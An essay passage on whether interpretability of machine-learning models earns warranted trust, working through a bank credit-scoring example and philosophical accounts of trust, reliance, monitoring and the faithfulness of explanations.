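# Interpretability and Trust in AI: Whose Trust, and What It Should Rest On

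## The claim that interpretability earns trust

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works or why it gave a particular output. A model is a program whose behaviour comes more from data than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs closely match the known outcomes of past cases. Large models have so many parameters that nobody, including their developers, can fully follow how an input becomes an output. Researchers who study this problem often justify their work by appeal to trust. They argue that people will trust a model once they can understand it, and that until then they will not, or should not.

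Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applicants. The model takes in a few facts about each applicant (the average age of their accounts, their debt ratio, and their number of late payments and of accounts in good standing) and returns a score. A higher score should mean a better chance of repayment. A loan officer reads the score and decides whether to lend. She is the model's operator, the person who uses its output to make a decision, and the applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. One applicant gets a low score, but the officer would have approved the loan based on the file alone. According to the claim, she will be more willing to follow the score if she can see how the model arrived at it.

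Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, took the four inputs from a technical report by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as one reason. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The bank could use the same method, or it could train a neural network, which passes the inputs through many layers of such sums. The network might predict repayment better, but its weights would mean little to the officer.

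### Who has made the claim

Researchers have wanted programs to explain themselves since the early days of AI. According to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, most early systems worked by logical inference and could provide a trace of their steps, which researchers used to build explanations. But a summary of a system's inner workings was not enough to give users an explanation they could use. Interpretability has been proposed as a means to trust since at least 1998, the date of one of the papers Lipton lists as making that claim.

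Kim's MIT doctoral thesis, *Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human Machine Collaboration* (2015), states the claim in the form that later writers quote. Kim contrasted product recommendations, where a bad output does little harm, with emergency planning and medicine, where it can lead to deaths. She wrote that systems in these high-risk fields must be "transparent to earn experts' trust" and to become part of the experts' routine. The thesis takes this as a premise. The results Kim summarises from her experiments with people concern how well they could interpret her model, not whether experts would come to trust it.

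A year later, in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) began from a similar worry, that people will not use a model or prediction they do not trust. They presented LIME, a tool for explaining single predictions of any model, and argued that explanations help people to trust and use machine learning if the explanations are "faithful and intelligible". In support they cited earlier work in which explanations made people more willing to accept film recommendations. That work is evidence about acceptance, and a viewer can accept a recommendation because of an explanation that has nothing to do with how the system picked the film, which is presumably why they required explanations to be faithful.

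DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, then funded research on this claim. It called for proposals on explainable AI in 2016, and the work ran from May 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built models and explanation interfaces, while another studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha write that the aim was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. One intended user was an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a data-mining system that often raises false alarms. An analyst who believed every alarm would trust the system too much, so the word "appropriately" matters. DARPA wanted users to have the right amount of trust, and the evaluation plan included experiments with people to test whether explanations produced it.

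Companies, journals and standards bodies also took up the idea. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022), which argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, collects several of their statements. Google's guidance on good practice called interpretability "crucial" to trusting AI systems, and an editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* called opening algorithms to interpretation "a necessary first step". Shen also cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for the view that explainability is necessary to determine that a system is trustworthy. The NIST draft he cites, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021), is more guarded. It lists explainability, with accuracy and reliability, among the characteristics a system needs, but warns that a system with all of them may still not be widely adopted, because the user decides whether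 to trust it. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023, but NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its risk-management framework for AI, includes "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with others such as safety and privacy. NIST is now revising the framework.

These claims differ. Kim and Ribeiro and colleagues were talking about what users will do, DARPA was concerned with whether users' trust fits the system, and NIST's framework describes a quality the system could have even if no user trusted it. The general belief that interpretability is linked to trust has nonetheless lasted. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) still find interpretability among the properties that scholars treat as relevant to trust. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) call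 the link from explanation to trust a "commonly held assumption", but they doubted it enough to test it against 90 studies.

### What counts as interpretable

Testing the claim requires a definition of interpretability, and the field has not agreed on one. Lipton complained in 2016 that papers called their models interpretable without saying in what sense, as though the meaning were obvious. He found two different questions in those papers, "how does the model work?" and "what else can the model tell me?"

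A model is transparent if a person can follow its working directly, as a whole or part by part. Its opposite is a black box, a model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose working they cannot follow. Lipton distinguishes three levels at which a model can be transparent.

Lipton's test for a model as a whole is simulatability, which means that a person could use the input and the parameters to work through every calculation behind the output in a reasonable time. A linear model with few inputs meets this test. The loan officer could work out the applicant's score herself with the four weights and a calculator. Size matters more here than the type of model. Lipton points out that a linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

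Lipton uses "decomposability" to mean transparency at the level of a model's parts, where each input, parameter and calculation must make sense on its own. His example is a medical decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, in which one branching point reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A doctor can understand that test even if the whole tree is too big to hold in mind. The bank would lose this kind of transparency if it bought anonymised inputs, because the officer couldn't tell what a weight on "factor 17" meant. Even a weight with a plain label can mislead. Lipton notes that in a model of flu risk, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

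The last level is the training algorithm. With a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even for data that nobody has collected yet. A bank that retrains its model every month on new loans might find that reassuring, but it would not help the officer with the low score in front of her. The methods for training deep neural networks work very well in practice, but researchers cannot guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem.

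Lipton's second question leads to post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of an output produced after the fact that may or may not describe how the output arose. To explain the applicant's low score, the bank's software might print a sentence attributing it to the debt ratio, mark the inputs whose small changes would move the score most, or bring up earlier applicants whom the model represents internally as similar. The bank can then keep its neural network, and whatever accuracy it gains from it, and still have something to show the officer. Gunning and Aha describe a tension in which the models that predict best are often the hardest to explain, though they call their graph of it notional. Lipton doubts that the ranking is so simple, because a linear model often needs heavily reworked inputs to compete with a neural network, and by then its parts may no longer make sense to anybody.

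A post-hoc explanation can sound plausible without being faithful, that is, without correctly reporting what the model computed. Lipton describes a system by Samantha Krening and colleagues in which one model chose actions and a second put the strategy into words. They trained the second model to imitate human players' explanations, so its sentences could be convincing and still misdescribe the first model's choices. Lipton adds that people also give unfaithful explanations. Admissions officers have cited applicants' "leadership" to explain decisions in which journalists and social scientists found racial or gender discrimination.

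Ribeiro and colleagues observe that usually only the full description of a model is completely faithful to it. They settle for local fidelity, which requires an explanation to match how the model behaves on cases close to the one in question. For the loan applicant, a locally faithful explanation correctly predicts how the score would change if the debt ratio were a little lower, though it may be badly wrong about an applicant with a very different file. This is weaker than reporting what the model computed, because two quite different calculations can agree on nearby cases, and a locally faithful explanation would fit both.

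Large language models fit Lipton's categories awkwardly. Many of them write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If the bank gave such a model the applicant's file, it might produce a page about debt and late payments and then recommend refusal. The page may partly show how the model reached its recommendation, since the model generates the recommendation with the page as part of its input. A post-hoc explanation comes after the output, so it cannot have that influence. But the page does not make the model transparent, because the computation that produced each word is still hidden, and Atf and Lewis, citing work by Turpin, caution that such reasoning may not give the actual grounds for the answer. For the officer, the page is closer to a verbal explanation than to a set of weights, and she has the same reason to ask whether it is faithful.

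### Why people ask for it

Developers normally judge a predictive model by its accuracy on a test set, which is made up of past cases kept out of training. They need only the model's predictions and the true outcomes to calculate accuracy, so they can do this even for a black box. Lipton argues that people's requests for interpretations as well suggest they want something from the model that test accuracy doesn't measure.

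Some goals are hard to put in numbers. An employer wants a hiring model to pick productive staff while respecting ethics and the law, but only productivity is easy to write down as a training target. A lender can know how often its model is right without knowing whether the model treats applicants differently by race.

In other cases, people use a model under conditions that differ from those that produced its data. Lipton retells a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients had died less often in the records because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who should get urgent care would have taken that treatment away from them, and a test set drawn from the same records would not have revealed the problem. Credit scores have a milder version of this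 problem. Applicants can raise their scores by periodically requesting higher credit limits without changing their spending, which improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay. As more applicants do this, the model's past accuracy becomes a worse guide to its future accuracy.

Lipton's diagnosis is a good account of why people want interpretability, but it does not establish that interpretability gives them what they want. He acknowledges that better measures of performance might close some of the gap without interpretation, and that some of the demand for transparency may come only from institutional prejudice against new methods. He also asks how anyone would show that an explanation was "correct and not merely appeasing" under the proposed European right to an explanation for people affected by automated decisions. An appeasing explanation might well increase their trust.

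### What the claim leaves open

Suppose the bank officer gets her explanation, and her decisions then match the model's score more often than they used to. Whether the explanation has earned her trust depends on whether trust is a feeling of ease with the model, a belief that it will perform well, a willingness to let it decide, or something else. It also depends on whether "earned" means only that her trust went up, or that the model deserved it.

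Kim wrote about the trust of experts, and DARPA about the trust of people who act on a system's output, which in the example means the officer. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, his 2021 DARPA slides, Turek distinguishes developers, who want fine detail to repair a system, from end users, who want help with a decision, and regulators, who want to see that the pattern of decisions meets the rules. The loan applicant is in none of these groups. She has the most to lose from a wrong score, and an explanation that satisfies the officer may be of no use to her.

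What should any of them base their trust on? The officer could look at the reasons for this one score, or at how the model works across all applicants, or she could check how many people with low scores went on to default, without looking at the model's workings. People do trust some machines because of their results. Shen notes that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that heart patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop.

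## What it means to trust a model

The loan officer might say she trusts the bank's model because it is usually right, because she is comfortable with it, because it picks out the people the bank ought to lend to, or because she would be happy to let it decide without her. She could hold any of these attitudes without the others. Lipton considered roughly these four meanings when he asked what researchers mean by calling interpretability a prerequisite for trust. Interpretability would help with some of these kinds of trust much more than with others.

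### Four things trust might be

Lipton argues that if trust is only confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is demonstrably trustworthy and interpretability "would serve no purpose". On this definition, if the bank shows the officer that the model was right about 95 of every 100 loans in its test set, she already has the evidence she needs, and the weights would add nothing.

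The conclusion holds only if accuracy on past loans is a good guide to accuracy on future ones, which it may not be once applicants learn to game their scores. Test accuracy was a poor guide for the pneumonia model too. In such cases, a person who sees what the model depends on may spot the problem before borrowers default or patients die. So a defender of interpretability can accept Lipton's argument but reply that test results are seldom good enough to show whether a model should be trusted.

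Trust might also be a feeling. Lipton notes that a person could be more at ease with a model they understand well, even if the understanding served no obvious purpose. Interpretability can produce this kind of trust, but so can many other things. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, describe a physician who relies on a medical AI system because colleagues have praised it in passing or because its interface is easy to use. An invented explanation might put the loan officer at ease as well as a faithful one would. If trust is only a feeling of ease, interpretability may well earn trust, but the applicant gains nothing from that.

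Interpretability matters more if trust means confidence that the model will serve the real objective in the conditions where people will use it. Lipton's example is a model that forecasts crime to help a police force decide where to send officers. People may trust the model to predict accurately but not to account for racial bias in its training data or its own part in a cycle of over-policing and incarceration. Police records may show more offences in one neighbourhood partly because officers have patrolled it more. A model that learns from these records forecasts more crime there, the force sends more officers, and they record offences that would have gone unnoticed elsewhere. The new records then agree with the forecast, so the model could appear accurate for years while the force deployed its officers less and less fairly.

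An analyst who could see that the forecast depended heavily on past arrests would have a reason to ask how those arrests came about. To answer that, she would also need to know something about policing. The explanation would correctly show that arrests raise the forecast, but the bias would lie in what the police had done before anyone built the model.

*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical debate, describes a tool built by Datta, Sen and Zick that measures how much each input influences a model's output. Their example is Mr X, a 23-year-old from Vietnam whom a model had classified as having a low income although he had $14,000 in capital gains. Only 2.1 percent of people with gains above $10,000 are reported as having low incomes, so the result was surprising, and a reader might suspect that his country of origin had counted against him.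 The tool attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education. An accuracy figure could not have addressed that suspicion. But education or marital status can stand in for ethnicity if they differ between ethnic groups, so the explanation does not prove that the model treats the groups alike.

Durán and Pozzi also discuss a neural network by Wu and Zhang that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals, with a reported accuracy of about 95 percent. They argue that nobody should trust its outputs, however accurate, because a judge who sentenced someone for the curve of their nose would violate that person's rights. This counts against equating trust with confidence in performance. It gives little support to the case for interpretability, because the only input is a face, and people can see what is wrong with using it without examining how the network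 works.

Finally, trusting a model could mean being comfortable giving up control to it. Lipton argues that this kind of trust depends on which cases the model gets right as well as how many. Suppose the officer, working alone, would misjudge 10 of every 100 applicants. Model A misjudges 8, all of them among the 10 she gets wrong, so letting it decide would correct two of her mistakes and add none. Model B also misjudges 8, but she would have judged all of those applicants correctly. Letting model B decide would also mean two fewer mistakes, because it would correct her 10 and add 8 of its own. But the bank could do better still by keeping her to catch those 8, provided she can tell when to overrule the score.

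The bank can find out which kind of model it has from the model's predictions, the officer's own judgements and the outcomes, without examining the model's internals. The outcomes will be incomplete, because a lender does not see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Once the bank knows it has model B, an explanation becomes useful because it might help the officer recognise one of the 8 mistakes when she reviews that case. However, she is then supervising the model and has not given up control.

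### Trust and reliance

Most of these attitudes would make as much sense towards a lift as towards a colleague. Many philosophers think this description of trust is incomplete, because they distinguish trusting something from merely relying on it. Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way, as people do when they take a lift.

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) contains a well-known version of the distinction between trust and reliance. Baier imagines customers who must keep buying from the local shop after somebody has poisoned food on its shelves. They still rely on the shop, and perhaps on the poisoners' fear of the new security guards, but they no longer trust. In her view, trust means relying on other people's good will, and not just on their habits, fears or greed. A person who trusts can be let down, or even betrayed. Kant's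 neighbours only used his regular habits as a clock, so if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She then adds that people trust someone *with* something, such as their health, their child or their post, and leave that person some discretion in looking after it. In some villages, postmen read Baier's postcards and told her the news as they handed them over. This wasn't part of their normal job, but because they knew her plans, they could deliver her letters to a new address without instructions. But a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to her, even if she meant it kindly. Discretion is useful but also risky, because a person who abuses it can pass off the harm as an honest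 mistake.

The officer seems to rely on the score as Kant's neighbours relied on Kant. The model has no good will towards her or the applicant that it could withdraw. Baier's remarks about discretion fit the case better, because the bank lets the model weigh debt against late payments in ways that nobody specified. If the weighing harms some applicants, it may be a long time before anyone notices.

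For Katherine Hawley, to trust people to do something is to rely on them to meet a commitment that one takes them to have. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, quotes her example of a glass vase. If I trust you to look after the vase and you carelessly break it, I may feel betrayed and ask for an apology. If I put it on a shelf and the shelf collapses, I may be upset, but feeling betrayed by the shelf would be out of place. Hawley also separates distrust from a mere lack of trust. Drawing on her work, Durán and Pozzi describe a patient who neither trusts nor distrusts her doctor to repair her car, since car repair is not part of the doctor's role. Similarly, saying that the officer cannot trust the model need not mean that she should distrust it.

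C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) that we can trust things other than people. To trust something, in his view, is to stop questioning whether it will do its job. A climber can trust her rope in this sense, and can feel something like betrayal if it fails. On this account, the officer trusts the model once she no longer asks whether the score is right.

In management research, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. People grant it according to how they judge the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. The paper concerns people in organisations, and only part of this list applies to a credit model. Ability corresponds to accuracy. Integrity, which means keeping to principles that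 the truster accepts, might correspond to scoring all applicants by the same acceptable standard. Nothing in the credit model corresponds to benevolence, although the applicant might reasonably look for it in the bank.

These definitions share a core that can apply to a model. Trust is the attitude of accepting vulnerability to the model because one believes it will do what people expect of it. Reliance is acting on the model's output, whatever one's attitude. An officer whose manager orders her to follow every score relies on the model completely but may not trust it at all.

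Trustworthiness, by contrast, belongs to whoever or whatever receives the trust. Durán and Pozzi recall Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. They think her patients very likely trusted her, since they had no way of knowing she was unqualified. Prejudice about race or gender can also lead people to withhold trust from someone who deserves it. A model is trustworthy if it can actually do what people trust it to do, regardless of how the officer feels about it.

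### Can anyone trust a machine?

Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". Philosophers disagree about what that factor is, with good will and commitment among the candidates. If either is essential, it is hard to see how a person could trust a machine, and several philosophers have concluded that nobody can.

Mark Ryan reached this conclusion in 2020, after examining three accounts of trust that Durán and Pozzi set out. On the affective account, the trusted party must be moved by the fact that someone is counting on them. A friend who keeps a secret only to stay out of trouble does not qualify. On the normative account, the trusted party must have obligations and be open to blame for failing to meet them. On the rational account, trust needs neither, and the truster only estimates how likely the other party is to behave as hoped.

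An AI system has no feelings and cannot be held responsible, so it fails the affective and normative tests of trust. It can pass the rational test, but Ryan thinks this does not show that it can be trusted, because people also estimate probability when they rely on a shelf. The rational account cannot explain why a broken promise feels different from a broken shelf. Ryan therefore wants people to replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop it.

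Joshua Hatherley, also writing in 2020, came to a similar view about AI in medicine. He says that we rely on people when we predict that they will behave in a certain way, and trust them when we judge that they *ought* to. Since AI systems cannot have obligations, he regards the pursuit of trustworthy AI as a conceptual misunderstanding.

Others object to the consequences of talking about trust in machines. Joanna Bryson warns that developers and owners could evade liability by blaming the characteristics of their software. A bank would be doing something like this if it told an applicant "the model turned you down." DeCamp and Tilburt worry that if patients learn to speak of trusting accurate machines, they may come to see accuracy as all there is to trust, and place less value on trusting a doctor's motives.

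Philosophers on the other side mostly agree that AI systems lack feelings and full responsibility, and look for a kind of trust that does not require them. Starke and colleagues argue that an AI system can have a minimal form of agency. They compare it to the Berlin key, which cannot be taken out of the lock until the user locks the door. They count the key as an agent in a thin sense because it helps make people follow a rule, and they think an AI system can be an agent in this sense too. They hold that a high level of interpretability gives people good reason to trust the system's "intentions" in a correspondingly weak sense. Durán and Pozzi doubt that agency this weak can support the expectations that come with trust, and they seem right, since nobody holds a key responsible for anything.

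Philip Nickel proposes that physicians trust a medical AI system when they give it discretionary authority, letting it answer, or help answer, questions they would otherwise settle themselves. They expect the system to work as it should, but the obligation to make it do so falls on the people who design and develop it, whom the physicians trust *through* the system. Margit Sutrop goes further and says that talk about trust in AI is really about trust in the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Durán and Pozzi reply that many systems keep learning and adapting, so their developers may be unable to foresee the behaviour that a user experiences as a breach of trust.

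Durán and Pozzi find that every defence of trust in AI presupposes some form of reliability. They do not take a side in the debate, but they urge researchers to deal with reliability thoroughly before asking whether a morally richer kind of trust is possible.

Donati is dissatisfied with both camps. She argues that trust comes in degrees and that autonomous systems probably belong somewhere between human agents and inanimate objects. She also examines Simion and Kelp's view that an AI system has obligations, which derive from what its designers built it to do or from what keeps it useful, and that it is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet them. On this view, the properties that matter depend on the system's job. Explainability may be crucial for a credit-scoring system, because it lets people understand why the lender rejected their mortgage application, but inessential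 for a diagnostic system whose explanations patients could not follow.

Donati thinks this account makes trust too broad, because it would cover relationships with no moral side. She prefers the view of Zanotti and colleagues that trust in AI rests on reliability but also has an ethical dimension, which includes fairness and respect for human autonomy. She argues by comparing a bookshelf that gives way with a driverless car that swerves towards one pedestrian and away from another. The car's failure may kill someone, and it follows from an assessment of the situation that people used to make themselves.

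The size of the harm can't separate the two cases, since a collapsing dam can kill thousands and nobody says it betrayed them. Donati sees this difficulty and discusses landmines, which also have a huge moral impact. She answers that an autonomous weapon, unlike a landmine, assesses a situation and decides under uncertainty. Her argument therefore depends on whether assessing a situation, without being able to answer for the result, is enough to make trust appropriate. Ryan and Hatherley would say it is not, and Donati leaves the question for further work.

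Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* that the European Union's AI Act refers to trustworthy AI, although from a legal perspective an instrument cannot possess trust, and some philosophical traditions treat trust as a relation strictly between humans. Because the vocabulary is now established, they extend it to technical artefacts by analogy. They attribute trust and trustworthiness to a network of relations in which humans still play a fundamental role, not to the artefact alone.

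Part of this dispute is about the word "trust", since Ryan and Nickel could agree on every fact about the bank's model and still disagree about whether the officer trusts it. But the choice of account affects what an explanation could be evidence of. If trust requires good will or commitment, a description of the model's weights can't show that the model has them, because it has neither. The description could still show something about the bank, such as that it took care to leave out an input that would unfairly disadvantage some applicants. If trust is a belief that the model will do what people expect of it, the explanation only has to bear on whether that belief is true.

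### Trusting and checking

According to one family of views, an officer who studies an explanation before she acts on each of a model's scores does not trust the model yet, because she is still checking its work. Ferrario and Loi call this idea "trust as anti-monitoring", meaning that to trust someone or something is to rely on them with little or no supervision. They find the same idea in Onora O'Neill's BBC Reith Lectures, where she warned that attempts to rebuild public trust through ever tighter institutional control can endanger it, because control expresses a lack of trust.

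Ferrario and Loi, in earlier work with Viganò, distinguished three forms of trust. Simple trust is a disposition to rely on something without monitoring it, without being based on any belief about its trustworthiness. Reflective trust is only the belief that something is trustworthy. Paradigmatic trust combines that belief with reliance without monitoring.

Four imaginary physicians illustrate how belief in a medical AI system and monitoring of it can vary separately. The first is an expert who has used the system many times, knows the errors it tends to make and has discussed its internal logic with the engineers. She believes on good grounds that it is trustworthy, and she hardly checks it. The second, who is more cautious, believes the system does what it promises only under supervision, so he keeps checking for obvious errors. The third, a technology enthusiast, checks as little as the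 expert does but without good grounds. The fourth started the job a few days ago and has never used the system. He has formed no belief about it and checks everything, which is reasonable in his position. Researchers who measured only how often each physician followed the system's advice could easily confuse the expert with the enthusiast.

Ferrario and Loi use these ideas to test the sentence "explainability fosters trust in AI". They argue that it is true if and only if explainability helps to justify the belief that the AI is trustworthy, and that belief leads people to monitor the AI less than they would without explanations. They also want the trust to be warranted, a term they take from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* by Jacovi and colleagues (2020), meaning that the AI's actual trustworthiness causes the trust. Suppose a physician has read about a system's good test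 results and justifiably believes that it is trustworthy. She would still like to supervise it, but her hospital gives her no chance to. By this definition she does not have warranted paradigmatic trust in the system, because her belief is not the reason she doesn't monitor it.

Ferrario and Loi conclude that explainability fails the test when the person trusting the AI is its user. They argue that an explanation does not represent how reliable an algorithm is. If the bank's model misjudges one applicant in five, it will still do so after the bank adds an explanation to every score. An explanation can help the officer decide whether a suspicious score is a mistake, which is valuable but is a form of monitoring. Insofar as explanations make decisions more reliable, they do so by getting her to monitor more, which is the opposite of trust as Ferrario and Loi define it.

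Developers may use explanations to find and repair a model's errors, which makes it more reliable, and users may then trust it more. Ferrario and Loi accept this but call the contribution indirect, because the repaired model's reliability is what justifies trust. A physician who cares only about accuracy has no reason to ask how the developers found the errors. They add that a physician has many other ways to check a system, such as consulting colleagues, looking for bias in the training data and analysing its past mistakes, and an explanation does not make these unnecessary.

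The argument concerns what users would be *justified* in doing. Ferrario and Loi admit that explanations may lead some physicians to check less, but they would count many of those physicians as mistaken. One of their examples is a physician who stops validating a system's outputs because a new feature lets him see summary statistics of its training data. An experiment in which explanations made people check less would therefore refute their argument only if it also showed that checking less was reasonable. *The Meaning of “Explainability Fosters Trust in AI”* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises an earlier, slightly more generous version of their paper, in which they allowed that explainability could justify trust in a limited number of interactions between physicians and medical AI.

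One way to defend the link between explanation and trust is to question Ferrario and Loi's definition of trust, as Durán and Pozzi do. They ask why reliance should need constant monitoring while trust does not. People rely on a lamp to light up without continually updating their beliefs about it, and nobody thinks this turns their reliance into trust. If so, the absence of monitoring does not distinguish trust from reliance. This is a strong objection to Ferrario and Loi's claim to have found what trust adds to reliance, but it is weaker against their point about explanations. They could still argue, without using the word "trust", that explanations do not justify people in checking a model less.

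Another reply is that reading explanations, though a form of monitoring, could justify less monitoring later. The officer might read the explanations for her first 200 scores, find nothing wrong and then stop reading them, much as Shen's pacemaker patients gradually stop taking their pulse. In Ferrario and Loi's own example, an expert physician came to trust a system partly by discussing its internal logic with its engineers. They also accept that explanations may help a physician understand how a system works before it enters clinical practice. It is hard to see why those explanations could not then be among the grounds for her later trust. Ferrario and Loi could answer that her trust was justified by her experience of the system's errors, just as the pacemaker patients' trust is justified by checking their pulse, which shows them results and not reasons. That may be so, but they would need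 to show that understanding a system's logic gives her no further grounds for trust once she knows its record.

Their definition also allows for degrees of trust, because it compares monitoring with explanations to monitoring without them. The officer might spend half an hour reworking each file without explanations, but with them spend only two minutes on most files and half an hour on the few where the explanation looks odd. She still checks every score, but she monitors far less than before. She has good reason to do this if wrong scores tend to come with odd explanations. If their explanations look just like the others, she has saved time by missing errors. How often wrong scores come with odd explanations varies with the model and the explanation method, so it cannot be known in advance from Ferrario and Loi's reasoning.

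It also matters why a person checks. A regulator might require the officer to read every explanation, even if she is privately certain that the model is right. Her checking would then look like distrust even though she does not distrust the model. The definition by Mayer and colleagues allows for this because it treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, whether or not one can monitor. Ferrario and Loi could allow for it too, since they describe paradigmatic trust as a disposition to rely without monitoring. They already refuse to count a physician as trusting a model merely because she cannot check it. By the same reasoning, they should not count the officer as distrusting the model when she checks only because she has to.

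Baier thought trust was compatible with checking. *Baier's Hume*, a commentary on her work, lists two opposite ways in which she thought trust could go wrong. The truster may constantly watch and test the trusted person, or may be too afraid of insulting them to ask for any checking at all. Healthy trust between people lies somewhere between these and includes some checking. A model can't be insulted, so the officer can examine as many of its scores as she likes. The only drawbacks are the time it takes and the good scores she wrongly overrules. She therefore has less reason to stop checking a model than she would have with a colleague.

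Ferrario and Loi do find a role for explanations, in the public's trust in the model and its user together rather than the user's trust in the model. They call this pair the "AI-user dyad", and the applicant's loan depends on both the model and the officer. If explanations help the officer catch wrong scores, the pair becomes more reliable even though the model does not, and that may give the public a reason to trust the pair. Ferrario and Loi acknowledge that this sounds paradoxical, because the public must trust the users of AI not to trust it completely. The applicant has reason to want explanations that keep the officer looking for mistakes, and she would be worse off with explanations that persuaded the officer to stop.

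## Warranted and unwarranted trust

Two loan officers may trust the bank's model equally, one because she has compared its scores with repayments for years, the other because the software looks expensive. If the model got worse, the first officer would probably notice and trust it less, while the second would trust it as much as before. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg call the first officer's trust warranted and the second's unwarranted. They build up to this distinction from a definition of trust between people.

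### The definition step by step

Jacovi and colleagues borrow from sociology because people tend to attribute intentions to AI systems, even though the systems are tools. The definition they borrow, like that of Mayer and colleagues, treats trust as accepting vulnerability, here in the belief that the other party will look after one's interests. Vulnerability requires the risk of an unwelcome event, and the person who trusts must see that the event is both unwelcome and possible. In credit scoring, one of their examples, a wrong score could lead a loan officer to approve a borrower who defaults or reject an applicant who deserves a loan. An officer who thought the score could never be wrong would not be trusting the model, because she would see no risk to accept.

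Under this requirement, asking people whether they trust a model measures neither trust nor trustworthiness if the task is trivial and a wrong answer wouldn't affect them. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven datasets for developing interpretable language models. They judged only two or three suitable for studying trust, because in the others the task was too easy for people to need a model or a mistake had no consequences.

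People accept the risk because they want to anticipate how the other party will behave. The officer anticipates that the model will keep a contract, meaning a stated or implied expectation such as accuracy or equal treatment. This idea develops Hawley's view that trust concerns commitments. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, gives the example of an air-control system with a legal duty to calculate collisions correctly and within a time limit. Contracts also depend on context, since a medical model may work well on patients like those in its training data and badly on others, so the question "Do you trust the model?" has no single answer. Jacovi and colleagues quote Robert Hoffman, who was sure his word processor would handle simple documents and just as sure it would crash on long ones.

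Their formal definitions use H for the person, M for the model and C for the contract.

| Term | Formal definition | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | M is trustworthy to C if M is capable of keeping C. | The model can score applicants as accurately as the bank expects. |
| Trust | H trusts M to C if H believes that M is trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions. | The officer believes the model can do this and lends on its scores, knowing that some may be wrong. |
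| Distrust | H distrusts M to C if H believes that M is not trustworthy to C and so does not accept vulnerability. | She believes the model cannot do this, so she will not lend on its scores. |
| Warranted trust | H's trust in M to C is warranted if M's trustworthiness to C causes it. | She trusts the model because it is accurate, and would trust it less if it were not. |
| Warranted distrust | H's distrust of M to C is warranted if M's lack of trustworthiness to C causes it. | She distrusts the model because it is inaccurate, and would stop if it improved. |

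They trace warranted trust to two sources, how the model reasons (intrinsic trust) and how it has behaved (extrinsic trust).

Sociologists usually judge trust between people by its outcome, and call it justified if the trusted person did not betray it. Jacovi and colleagues prefer to judge trust by its cause. Outcomes between people depend partly on luck, since someone who is able and willing to keep a promise may fall ill and fail. They think a model's capability is definite enough to assess directly. This helps the officer, who can learn very little from one default about a model that is supposed to be right 85 times in 100.

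### The polished interface

Suppose an officer trusts the scores because they appear in an elegant, responsive program. Good interfaces and good models often go together because projects with large budgets tend to have both, but neither causes the other. Her trust is unwarranted because it would not change if the bank made the model less accurate and kept the same interface. It may still do no harm for years if the model is accurate, and a manager who looked only at her results would see nothing wrong until the bank put a worse model behind the same interface.

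Jacovi and colleagues cite a real case from *ClinicalVis* (Ghassemi, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2018). Fourteen clinicians read the records of intensive-care patients and judged whether each patient would need a ventilator, or a drug to regulate blood flow, within 12 hours. They read some records in a conventional viewer and others in a new one that displayed the data as charts. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average confidence was 1.06 with the conventional viewer and 1.18 with the charts, a difference the researchers report as significant. Accuracy rose from 62.5 to 63.3 percent on the drug and from 55.4 to 58.9 percent on the ventilator, but the researchers report no significant improvement.

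The experiment fits the argument only loosely. Neither viewer contained an AI model, and the clinicians rated confidence in their own decisions, whereas Jacovi and colleagues describe confidence in a tool. Some of the added confidence may also have been deserved. For patients who went on to need the drug, both confidence and accuracy rose, with accuracy going from 50 to 69 percent. The patients who needed neither treatment illustrate the argument better, because the clinicians became more confident about them while accuracy fell from 72 to 68 percent.

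### Changing the model to test the trust

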